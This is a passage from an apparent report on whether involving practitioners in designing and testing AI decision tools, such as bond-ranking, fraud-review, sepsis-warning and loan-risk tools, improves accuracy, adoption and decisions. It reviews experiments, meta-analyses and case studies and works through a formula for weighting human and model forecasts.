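Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. These analysts scored about 0.5, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed less often on the explanations a firm most wants to catch. At least one analyst rejected 40 explanations, but both rejected only 20 of those. If developers tuned an AI judge to match the first analyst perfectly, the second would still dispute a fifth of its grades.

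The rubric therefore needs work before anyone tunes a judge to it. The analysts should go through the 20 disputed explanations together and find out why they disagree. Perhaps one rejects every explanation that doesn't mention when the company's debt falls due, while the other rejects such explanations only if the company is short of cash. Once they have written down a rule they agree on, they can grade 100 new explanations and calculate kappa again. The explanations need to be new because the analysts will remember what they agreed about the old ones.

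A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of kappa, and the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. Kappa also tends to be low when almost everything passes. If both analysts had accepted 85 explanations, both had rejected 5, and each had accepted 5 that the other rejected, they would have agreed on 90, but kappa would have been only 0.44. The disputed cases are therefore worth reviewing alongside kappa. Two analysts who learned the job at the same desk can also agree and both be wrong.

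### Testing on the real task

A rubric can be used to check that an explanation is accurate and complete, but not that it helps anyone decide, and asking users is a poor way to find out. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three professional fraud analysts who review orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves or rejects the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to the analysts, who can approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

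The experiment had seven conditions, with 500 past orders in each. The analysts saw the order details alone, then with the model's risk score, and then with both the score and an explanation. Three conditions used established explanation methods, each of which listed the six facts that had most influenced the score. Two others used placebo explanations, one listing facts chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

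The researchers measured success in money. They counted approving a fraudulent $100 order as a loss of $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays charges and attracts more fraud. They counted declining an honest $100 order as a loss of only $80, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. They then divided the total loss by what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Loss, as % of possible revenue | Average time per order (seconds) | Correct decisions (%) |
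|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5 | 79 | 77 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 51 | 82 |
| With one of three real explanations | 9.7 to 11.6 | 58 to 67 | 81 to 83 |
| With random facts | 9.0 | 56 | 83 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 62 | 81 |

The score made the analysts much faster, partly because they passed fewer orders to a senior colleague. It also made them more accurate, but mostly because they declined fewer honest orders. They caught about as much fraud as before, so the loss hardly changed. The real explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and random facts did about as well. Even so, the analysts felt better informed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with the real explanations.

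In an earlier experiment with the same analysts and retailer, the explanations had appeared to improve accuracy. But that experiment used an artificial sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, while the true rate among reviewed orders was 15%. It also counted all errors as equal and gave the analysts no option to pass a case on. A developer working without a fraud analyst could easily get these details wrong.

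The experiment had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in sequence, so by the end they may have learned to ignore the explanations. The methods also date from 2022, and a language model that writes two sensible sentences about an order might do better than a list of six facts. The experiment still shows why the firm has to check, and why that check should include a placebo.

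*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with twenty people in finance, mostly in Europe, including executives, developers and regulators. Each was asked to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a tool must meet before anyone considers using it. Ease of understanding then determined whether people adopted it. One interviewee had shown a business team charts made with SHAP, a family of methods that includes one of the three in the fraud experiment. The team was used to the coefficients of a simple regression and could not follow the charts. The interviewee had to build what the researchers call a translation layer, which classified each input's effect as linear, inverse or complex and described it in words.

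Others now have language models do the translating. The result can read well but have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and one interviewee insisted on constant manual checks. People also want different amounts of detail depending on their role. A customer may only need to hear that their balance is too low, while an auditor must be able to trace the steps behind that answer.

In interviews, practitioners can tell developers which explanations they would read and understand, which helps developers avoid charts that users ignore. But practitioners can't reliably judge whether those explanations improve their decisions, as the fraud analysts' rising confidence shows, so developers need an experiment to find out. The bond fund should therefore let its analysts choose the form of the explanations, then test those explanations on past cases, with the usual proportion of bad bonds,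 the true cost of each error and the option of asking a colleague.

### Shadow running and pilots

Tests on past cases are particularly weak in investment because the analysts remember what happened. Anyone who followed a company through its default will spot the warning signs the second time. Shadow running avoids this, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. The independent risk function keeps a log of the tool's forecast, the manager's decision and the eventual return on each bond.

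The most common way to spoil the log is to let the manager see the tool's ranking. The manager's decision is then no longer an independent comparison, so anyone who must see the ranking should record their own decision first. Another risk is judging the tool too soon. It forecasts six months ahead, so after a year the firm will have complete results for only the first six months of rankings. That covers about 125 mornings, but the forecasts overlap almost entirely and all come from one year's market. If credit conditions were good throughout, the log contains almost no evidence about bad ones. Practitioners can list the events the shadow run missed, such as a wave of downgrades, and the firm can then limit the tool's use until it has been tested during one.

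A shadow run also can't show how people will behave once they see the output. That takes a pilot, in which a small group uses the tool for real work. In March 2023, Morgan Stanley was testing its assistant with 300 advisers, and Fortune (2023) reported that it would eventually serve 16,000. By launch, 1,000 had tested it, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*. ING tried Katana on its emerging-markets desk in London. Traders saw a suggested price with a bar showing the algorithm's confidence, and could quote that price or their own, according to Faulkner's *ING Sharpens 'Katana' for AI Bond Pricing Boost*.

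In its announcement, ING reported faster pricing on 90% of trades and a 25% fall in trading costs. Braje later told Lee that traders who used Katana, compared with those who didn't, showed improvements of around 20% in how often they won the trade and in how narrowly they beat the second-best quote. It was wise to report both, because a trader can always win more often by offering prices that are too generous. But these are the bank's own figures, and if traders could choose whether to use Katana, those who did may have been better traders or may have used it on easier bonds. Neither measure covers what happened to the bonds afterwards, and a trader who suddenly wins more business may be winning trades that better-informed competitors didn't want.

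Take-up is even weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's customer stories, over 98% of Morgan Stanley's adviser teams and about 95% of Balyasny's investment teams use their tools. People evidently find the tools convenient, but the tools could be just as convenient if the answers were slightly worse than before. None of these companies tested whether involving practitioners in the design improved any of the tools.

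### Token participation and who owns the expertise

A firm can go through all of these steps and still give practitioners no influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or corrections, often without pay or without knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask for opinions during a short project. In participation as justice, the partnership is long-term and benefits both sides. They doubt that a company selling a product can achieve participation as justice, because its profits depend on using the product in many places without paying for new participation in each.

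The consultation that Delgado and colleagues found was also usually brief. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One researcher admitted in an interview that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues think such brief consultation can be worse than nothing if people share their knowledge and get nothing back, or if it gets in the way of more serious participation. In the bond fund, the firm might describe the tool as approved by the desk after a manager spent two hours on its colours.

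The same researchers are wary of stand-ins, including models trained on people's stated preferences. Such a model captures what people thought when they were asked, but their views change, sometimes during the exercise. The AI judge in the chatbot project has a similar limitation, because it will keep applying the criteria that six experts edited in the summer of 2025 until someone asks the experts again.

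Experts may also worry about giving away what makes them valuable. One consultant in the chatbot study joked about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a program that was trying to take their job. The consultants took part anyway, mainly because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. An investment firm can't count on that goodwill. It pays its analysts largely for their methods, and each reason they type when they override the tool gives the firm free training data for the next version. Analysts who expect the tool to replace them therefore have reason to explain as little as possible.

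Sloane and colleagues propose that organisations treat participants' contributions as work by asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who agree. They also want designers to fit each consultation to its setting and to keep a public record of failed participation so that others can learn from it. Delgado and colleagues want each project to state in advance which decisions participants can influence and how much their views will count. Szymanski and colleagues add that consent forms should say whether the material will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and that a licence-like agreement could limit its use to one organisation. They also suggest giving credit or a share of rights to people whose knowledge shapes the system, and having experts regularly review it, including any synthetic data made in their name.

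Compensating salaried analysts for this work mostly means giving them time to do it. If the firm wants an analyst to grade explanations for three hours a week, it should remove three hours of their other work and count the grading in their appraisal. Otherwise the task will go to whoever is least busy, who may not be the person whose judgement the firm wanted.

Consent is harder when a vendor is involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* that OpenAI now offers banks a version of ChatGPT that it developed with Morgan Stanley. Morgan Stanley had earlier secured a promise that OpenAI would not retain its data. Such a promise protects documents and client records, but it may not protect practitioners' advice about how a good tool should behave, which a vendor can build into a product for their competitors. A firm that lends its analysts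 to a vendor should settle in the contract how the vendor may use their advice, and tell the analysts the terms before the first workshop.

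## Does practitioners' part in design make the tools better?

Practitioners who help design a tool might make it more accurate, make their colleagues more willing to use it, or improve the decisions that follow, but one of these does not guarantee the others. If a trader persuades the developers of the bond tool to subtract trading costs, the ranking becomes more useful, but the fund gains nothing if the portfolio manager never looks at it. Or the manager might ask for a clearer screen and then use the tool every morning, but if the ranking is poor, the fund may do worse than before. Advocates of participation usually promise better decisions, but researchers have mostly measured user satisfaction.

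### Evidence from ordinary software

The broadest evidence comes from research on business software, most of it older than today's AI tools. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, He and King (2008) combined the results of 82 studies in a meta-analysis. They found participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with a stronger effect on users' attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. They also suspected that much of the effect on attitudes came from academics and consultants promoting participation so heavily. People who have often heard that participation is good may rate a system more favourably when they have taken part.

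Later reviews look more favourable, but their results depend on how the reviewers counted. Bano and Zowghi (2014), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, examined 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. They classed 52 (60%) as showing a benefit, 12 as showing harm and 23 as uncertain. Two older reviews they cite found positive results in 36% of 22 studies and 37% of 19 studies.

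Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, report a much higher share. Of 50 studies that linked the development process (mostly user participation) to a system's success, 47 were positive and three negative. But they collected only statistically significant correlations, so a study that found no clear relationship would not have been counted. On the other hand, they classed a study as negative if even one of its correlations was negative.

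The correlations in those 50 studies ranged from −0.47 to 0.69. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even at the highest correlation, participation accounted for slightly less than half of the differences in success (0.69² ≈ 0.48). At a correlation of 0.3, it would account for only 9%.

This research seldom defines success as better decisions. User satisfaction was the most common measure in Abelein and Paech's collection. Hwang and Thorn's *The effect of user engagement on system success*, which pooled 25 studies, found moderate correlations between participation and system quality, use and satisfaction. Mao and Markus (2004), in *A Critical Evaluation of User Participation Research*, knew of no study that had compared the effects of participation across types of system, such as decision support and routine transaction processing.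 The type of system could matter a great deal, because a payroll clerk would probably notice if a new screen paid people incorrectly, while a bond manager can be satisfied for years with a ranking that doesn't improve decisions.

Most of these studies are also surveys, which can't show what caused what. A well-run company may consult its staff and also build good software. Participation can also go along with worse results. Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues, in *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects*, followed 29 commercial projects and found that those with a user representative on the team had more difficulties with the process, the product and overall success. Abelein and Paech think this finding is reasonable because participation uses up a project's resources. But a project manager might also bring in users because a project is already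 in trouble.

He and King conclude that a firm should design participation around its goal. If it wants people to accept the system, it should give many future users a sense that the system matters to them. If it wants better performance, it should make sure developers get the knowledge they lack. For the bond tool, two afternoons with the right trader might be enough to provide that knowledge, while a workshop for the whole desk could provide none of it.

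### An experiment to treat with suspicion

One often-cited experiment appears to separate these explanations. *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) describes a 19-month study of 516 clerical accounting staff who were getting a new application. One group had no say in its design, a second could express opinions without real influence, and a third could affect the outcome. According to the paper, the third group's performance improved most. The second group gained more than the first in attitude and involvement, but not in performance.

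Critics of token participation would expect this result, but the data may not be genuine. A university investigation concluded in 2014 that James Hunton had fabricated the data behind two other papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 33rd retraction*. He later reached 37 retractions, and the investigators wrote that all the research from his years at Bentley University "must now be considered suspect", according to Retraction Watch. The American Accounting Association alone retracted 25 of his articles. Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct* dates them to between 1996 and 2013, a period that includes the participation experiment. The journal's page for the experiment carries no retraction notice, but nobody should base a decision on it unless someone can verify the data.

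Some of the literature already relies on this experiment. Mao and Markus, writing ten years before the investigation, cite it as support for the view that participation works better when users can influence the design. That view may still be right, but there is less evidence for it than older reviews suggest. Another of Hunton's papers, relevant to people in investment, is a field study of how professional buy-side analysts rely on decision aids. Its journal retracted it after finding no credible evidence that the data were valid.

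### Two warnings for sepsis

Hospital software that monitors patients' records and warns staff of likely sepsis is a closer parallel to the bond tool. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment works better if it starts early. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its tool, Sepsis Watch, with the staff who would use it. Many other American hospitals got theirs from Epic, which supplies their electronic records.

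Sendak and colleagues (2020) describe Duke's approach in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. An earlier automatic alert at the hospital had raised so many false alarms that nurses dismissed most of them. For the new tool, doctors, nurses and data scientists decided together what counted as sepsis and who should be told about it. They chose to have a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watch a list of at-risk patients and phone the emergency doctor about those who need attention, rather than use another pop-up message. The tool went live in November 2018.

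*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) found that some design work remained even after practitioners had taken part, and the nurses had to fit the tool to the hospital themselves. They learned when to call a busy doctor and how to raise a concern with someone who outranked them. A hospital that copied only the software would not get these skills.

Epic trained its sepsis prediction model on records from three health systems and supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. It missed the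 other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of the total. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic disputed the study's approach.

The model's accuracy score depends heavily on which predictions are counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's model at the same hospital. It scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspected infection, the model did little better than chance. Once a doctor orders tests and antibiotics, those orders are in the record, and a model can use them to "predict" sepsis. A nurse would see at once that such a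 warning is useless, but it still raises the model's accuracy score.

Sepsis Watch has scored above 0.9, both at Duke and at hospitals in Ohio, where Valan and colleagues tested it in *Evaluating Sepsis Watch Generalizability* (2025). The difference between that score and the 0.63 from Michigan does not measure the effect of participation. The Duke tool was made for emergency departments, whereas the Michigan test covered patients throughout the hospital, and the studies defined sepsis differently. Duke also used a more complex model and trained it on its own patients, which would probably have helped even without practitioners' involvement, and it assigned nurses to watch the list. Much of the early evidence came from the team that built the tool.

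The evidence that patients benefit is stronger for Epic's model than for Duke's. Duke has reported fewer deaths from sepsis since the launch, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and hospitals improve their sepsis care for many reasons. Epic's model has been part of a randomised trial. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital either to usual care or to care in which the model's warning also went to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the second group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. Over four weeks, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for patients in usual care.

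A vendor's model that had performed poorly elsewhere apparently helped patients when a hospital sent its warnings to people who could act on them. This suggests that practitioners may contribute more by deciding who receives a warning and what that person should do next than by improving the prediction. Epic later gave hospitals more of a role in the model too. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that the company had overhauled it and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

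### Watson for Oncology

A tool can still fail when experts are closely involved in making it. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, trained IBM's Watson for Oncology to recommend treatments for cancer patients. Ross and Swetlitz, who investigated the product for STAT in 2017 and 2018, reported that the training relied largely on invented patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and only one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. Internal IBM documents described some of the tool's advice as unsafe and incorrect, although the reporters found no evidence that it had harmed a patient.

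Doctors elsewhere got very different results. A hospital in Denmark dropped the tool after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. Doctors agreed with the tool in about half of the cases in a South Korean study of colon cancer, and in 93% of breast cancer cases at an Indian hospital. These figures don't establish who was right, because a doctor can disagree with a good recommendation. Some disagreement also reflects which drugs a country's insurers pay for, or how old its patients tend to be. The comparisons also didn't show that patients lived longer when their doctors used the tool. IBM eventually stopped selling it.

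The weakness was that there were few experts and their circumstances were similar. If two doctors write 635 cases, the cases still reflect only two people's opinions. Where good oncologists would split evenly between two treatments, the model learns whichever those two doctors prefer and presents it to a hospital in another country as the best choice. More cases from the same doctors would only make the model more consistent.

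An investment firm could easily do the same. Suppose the bond tool's developers rely on one respected analyst with fifteen years' experience of large American companies' bonds. The analyst's rules about debt may fail for a family-controlled company in Brazil, where the courts treat bondholders differently. The developers would need analysts from other markets, preferably some trained elsewhere, and a record of the cases where they disagreed. They would also need to check the rules against what happened to the bonds. Watson's trainers were experts, but their agreement with a tool they had trained could not reveal its mistakes.

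### Letting people adjust the tool

The best experiments on whether people use a tool look at letting them change its output, which is narrower than giving them a part in its design. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real school pupils had ranked, from 1 to 100, in a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. All of them learned that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 places on average.

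Among participants who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, with no changes allowed, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 places, and 73% among those who could replace half of its forecasts with their own. Participants who could make changes also made smaller errors overall, because more of them used the model and it forecast better than they did.

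The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust the forecasts by either 10 places or 5, and to 68% when they could adjust them by only 2.

A third experiment looked at what the adjustments did to accuracy. Participants made ten forecasts by a method that the researchers assigned at random, then saw their results and chose a method for ten more. In the first round, people who could adjust the model freely did significantly worse than people who had to accept its forecasts. These were the average errors in the second round:

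| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (places) |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 places | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. People picked their own method in this round, so some groups may have had better forecasters than others. Still, both rounds suggest that the adjustments added little or no useful information. The benefit came from getting people to use the model at all, and limiting their adjustments preserved that benefit.

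None of the participants was a professional forecaster. They had only the nine facts about each pupil that the model used, whereas a credit analyst may know something that isn't in the bond tool's data. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments might improve accuracy in such cases.

The second experiment is a little worrying for anyone designing a tool. If people will accept a model when they can move its forecasts by two places in a hundred, a firm may be able to win its analysts' acceptance by giving them a say that changes almost nothing. High use of a tool after a series of workshops is therefore poor evidence that the workshops gave anyone influence.

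### When the tool is wrong

Greater use helped in these experiments because the model was more accurate than the people. Suppose a tool is wrong by 18 points on average and its users by 24. If 30 of 100 people use it, the group's average error is 22.2 points (0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 24). If a more agreeable design raises that to 75 people, the average error falls to 19.5. Now suppose the market changes and the tool's error rises to 30 points while the users' error stays at 24. The group's average error would be 25.8 points with 30 people using the tool and 28.5 with 75, so the more agreeable design would increase the error by 2.7 points, as much as it had reduced it before.

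Users may be slow to notice the mistakes. In the third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the model in the first round rated it more highly relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Both groups had the same model, so being able to change its forecasts raised people's trust in it without making it more accurate, and would presumably do the same for a worse model. In a bond fund, the mistakes would also coincide, because every manager who followed the tool would want to sell the same bonds in the same week.

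A better goal is for people to pay attention to the tool when it might change their minds and ignore it otherwise. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) tried to design for this in *Unremarkable AI*. Their tool predicts how long a patient with heart failure would survive after receiving a mechanical heart pump. Earlier fieldwork had found that the senior doctors who decide on these implants rarely do so in front of a computer and see no need for help with most patients. These doctors probably would not have used a separate program that they had to consult.

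The designers therefore put the prediction in a corner of the slides the whole team looks at when it meets to discuss a patient. Doctors can ignore the prediction if it matches their view, but if it doesn't, everyone in the room can see the conflict, and a junior colleague can point to the chart without having to claim to know better than the surgeon. Two clinicians helped shape the slides. The researchers then interviewed 17 clinicians at three hospitals and showed the design at meetings in two of them.

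The clinicians mostly welcomed the tool, but the hospitals would not allow the researchers to show them predictions for current patients. The study therefore found that doctors would probably see the tool and accept it, but not whether it would change their decisions or improve them. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) studied scientists and software developers and concluded that, to use such systems well, experts need training and continuing contact with the people who build them, as well as good design.

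### How strong the evidence is, and what a trial would need

Some claims for practitioners' participation have much better evidence than others, and the claim that matters most to an investment firm has the least evidence.

| Claim | Best evidence | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Users who take part are more satisfied | Dozens of surveys, combined in several reviews | The link is fairly well established, its cause less so |
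| People use a tool more if they can adjust its output | Randomised experiments | Strong for laboratory and online volunteers, untested there on professionals |
| Practitioners' knowledge makes the tool more accurate | Case studies | Plausible, but nobody has measured how much it adds |
| Taking part in design leads to better decisions or results | Before-and-after figures and one suspect experiment | Weak |

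The Cleveland trial compared a warning with no warning, so it didn't test whether involving practitioners in design makes a tool better. To test that, researchers would have to compare tools built with practitioners to tools built without them.

To test whether practitioners' participation makes tools more accurate, a large asset manager could give twenty development teams the same data, budget and deadline, and ask each to build a tool that ranks bonds. Ten teams, chosen at random, would spend a fifth of their hours with traders and analysts. The other ten would spend those hours on more data work and testing, because participation takes time that teams could use in other ways. The independent risk function would then measure accuracy by scoring all twenty tools on the following year's bonds, after trading costs.

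To measure use and results, the firm would randomly assign the finished tools to portfolio managers who had not helped build any of them. A separate group would receive the tools they had helped build. If only the second group used its tools more, the cause would be the managers' attachment to their own work, not a better design.

Twenty teams would not be enough for such a trial. With ten in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' averages were about 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is a huge effect. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 teams in each group. Few firms could pay for that, which may be why the literature consists of surveys and individual case studies.

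A firm can learn something useful for much less money by testing one contribution at a time. If a trader proposes a new target for the bond tool, the developers can train two models that differ only in their target and run both in shadow mode. Both would rank the same two thousand bonds every morning, so a rise or fall in the whole market would affect them alike. The firm could compare the returns, after trading costs, on the fifty bonds each model ranked highest. A difference of 0.2% a year on a $2 billion fund would be worth $4 million a year, which would pay for a lot of the trader's time. The comparison would also show whether a suggestion that sounded sensible in the workshop had made the ranking worse.

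## When does a practitioner with an AI tool decide better than either alone?

Suppose the bond tool is finished and works well, but it gives a high ranking to a bond that the portfolio manager would have sold. The fund could follow the tool, follow the manager or combine their views. Complementarity means that a person and a tool together decide better than either would alone. A tool can help an analyst without meeting this standard. If it raises the analyst's accuracy from 60% to 70% but would have scored 75% by itself, the fund would do better to use the tool alone.

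### How much weight a second forecast deserves

Suppose a fund has both an AI tool and a credit analyst forecast the six-month returns of risky bonds. Neither tends to be too high or too low, but the tool's typical error (the standard deviation of its errors) is 8 percentage points and the analyst's is 12. The fund may still gain from listening to the analyst, because if the two make different mistakes, combining their forecasts cancels some of them.

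Call the tool's error A, the analyst's error P and the correlation between their errors r. A correlation of 0 means that the tool's mistake on a bond gives no hint of the analyst's, and 1 means that their mistakes always move together. If the mixture puts a share w of the weight on the analyst and the rest on the tool, then:

(error of the mixture)² = w²P² + (1 − w)²A² + 2w(1 − w)rAP

Starting from the tool alone, a very small weight on the analyst changes this by about 2w(rAP − A²). The change is a reduction only if rP is less than A, so the analyst helps only when:

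r < A / P

Here A / P is 8/12, or 0.67. At exactly that correlation, the analyst's forecast is no more useful than the tool's own forecast with random noise added, and it deserves no weight. At lower correlations, the best weight is:

w = (A² − rAP) / (A² + P² − 2rAP)

The analyst's error is 12 in every row of this table:

| Tool's error | Correlation | Best weight on the analyst | Error at that weight | Error with equal weights |
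|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 50% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 31% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 23% | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 7% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1% | 4.0 | 6.9 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the best mixture puts about 23% of the weight on the analyst's estimate and cuts the error from the tool's 8 to about 7.5. An equal average of the two estimates has an error of 8.1, which is worse than the tool's alone, even though the analyst's estimate adds useful information. If developers then halve the tool's error to 4, the analyst's best weight falls to about 1%, although the analyst is as accurate as before. An equal average would then be much less accurate than the tool alone.

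Firms seldom know how closely an analyst's errors correlate with a model's. An analyst and a model that read the same company reports will tend to make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises this problem about researchers who work with AI. The correlation will usually be higher if the analyst sees the model's forecast before making their own. A firm can estimate it from a shadow run, provided the analysts write down their forecasts before seeing the model's.

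### When people do the combining

A computer can use past forecasts to calculate the best weight for each judgement. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains from combining independent judgements this way as well documented. In most workplaces, though, a person looks at the tool's output and combines it with their own judgement in their head.

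*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

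The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair to it, because luck helps determine which one scores higher. But the comparison was just as unfair where people were stronger, and the combination still did better.

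One research team used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the tools most worth buying, those that outperform a firm's practitioners, are also the ones whose results practitioners are likely to make worse.

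The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read studies of generative AI and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the effects, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone, so it is unclear for the rest whether the person added anything. Some of the agents' misreadings may also have gone unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Combinations did better when people and AI handled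 different parts of a task, which fits the 2024 analysis, although that analysis had only three experiments of this kind.

People may also need time to learn when to trust a tool. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 decisions in a single session, and only ten studies told them whether they had been right. When people had both this feedback and the AI's explanations, person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.3, though with wide uncertainty. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

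A bond manager gets feedback only after six months, and that feedback is noisy. A good forecast can look bad because the whole market fell. The manager might need years to learn what a volunteer identifying birds could learn in an afternoon.

### Tests with professionals

Professionals seldom take part in these experiments, even though most of the tasks come from fields such as medicine and finance, according to a survey cited in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025). The tests that do use professionals often leave out the comparison with the AI alone. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, doctors and other medical staff decided how to treat injured children in 12 simulated cases. They made more correct decisions with the AI's information and recommendations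 than without any AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. But the researchers had simulated the AI to control its errors, so there was no real system whose decisions could be compared with those of the staff.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors using a language model have not always done better than the model alone in studies that tested doctors, the model, and the two together.

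In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) compared bankers alone, an AI alone and bankers using the AI, with 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Each banker judged ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating, and earned €10 if one of their recommendations, chosen at random, proved correct. After seeing the rating, the bankers still departed from the AI's recommendation on 30% of the loans. With the rating, they were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

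The bankers had the final say and used it often, but they did not measurably improve accuracy. The formula would predict this, because they saw the same seven facts about each borrower as the AI did. In practice, loan officers can telephone the borrower to learn more.

How a firm presents a tool may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's advice critically.

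### Stock analysts and an AI analyst

The largest test in investment covers forecasts of share prices twelve months ahead. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021; final version 2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI analyst and compared its forecasts with 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 professional analysts. For each analyst's forecast, the AI made one for the same company, using company reports and economic data available before the analyst's forecast. The researchers trained it only on data from earlier years.

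In the final version of the study, the AI was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of cases, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). The AI did best when there was a lot of public information to process. Analysts did better on companies whose value lies in things like research and staff, and on companies in distress or in fast-changing industries. In the draft, analysts also did better on small companies whose shares seldom trade.

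The researchers then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. This combined model beat the AI alone in nearly 55% of forecasts, according to LSU's *Man, Machine, and the Future of Work*. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and about 40% of the AI's. The analysts therefore knew something the AI did not, even though the AI's forecasts were more accurate than theirs more often than not.

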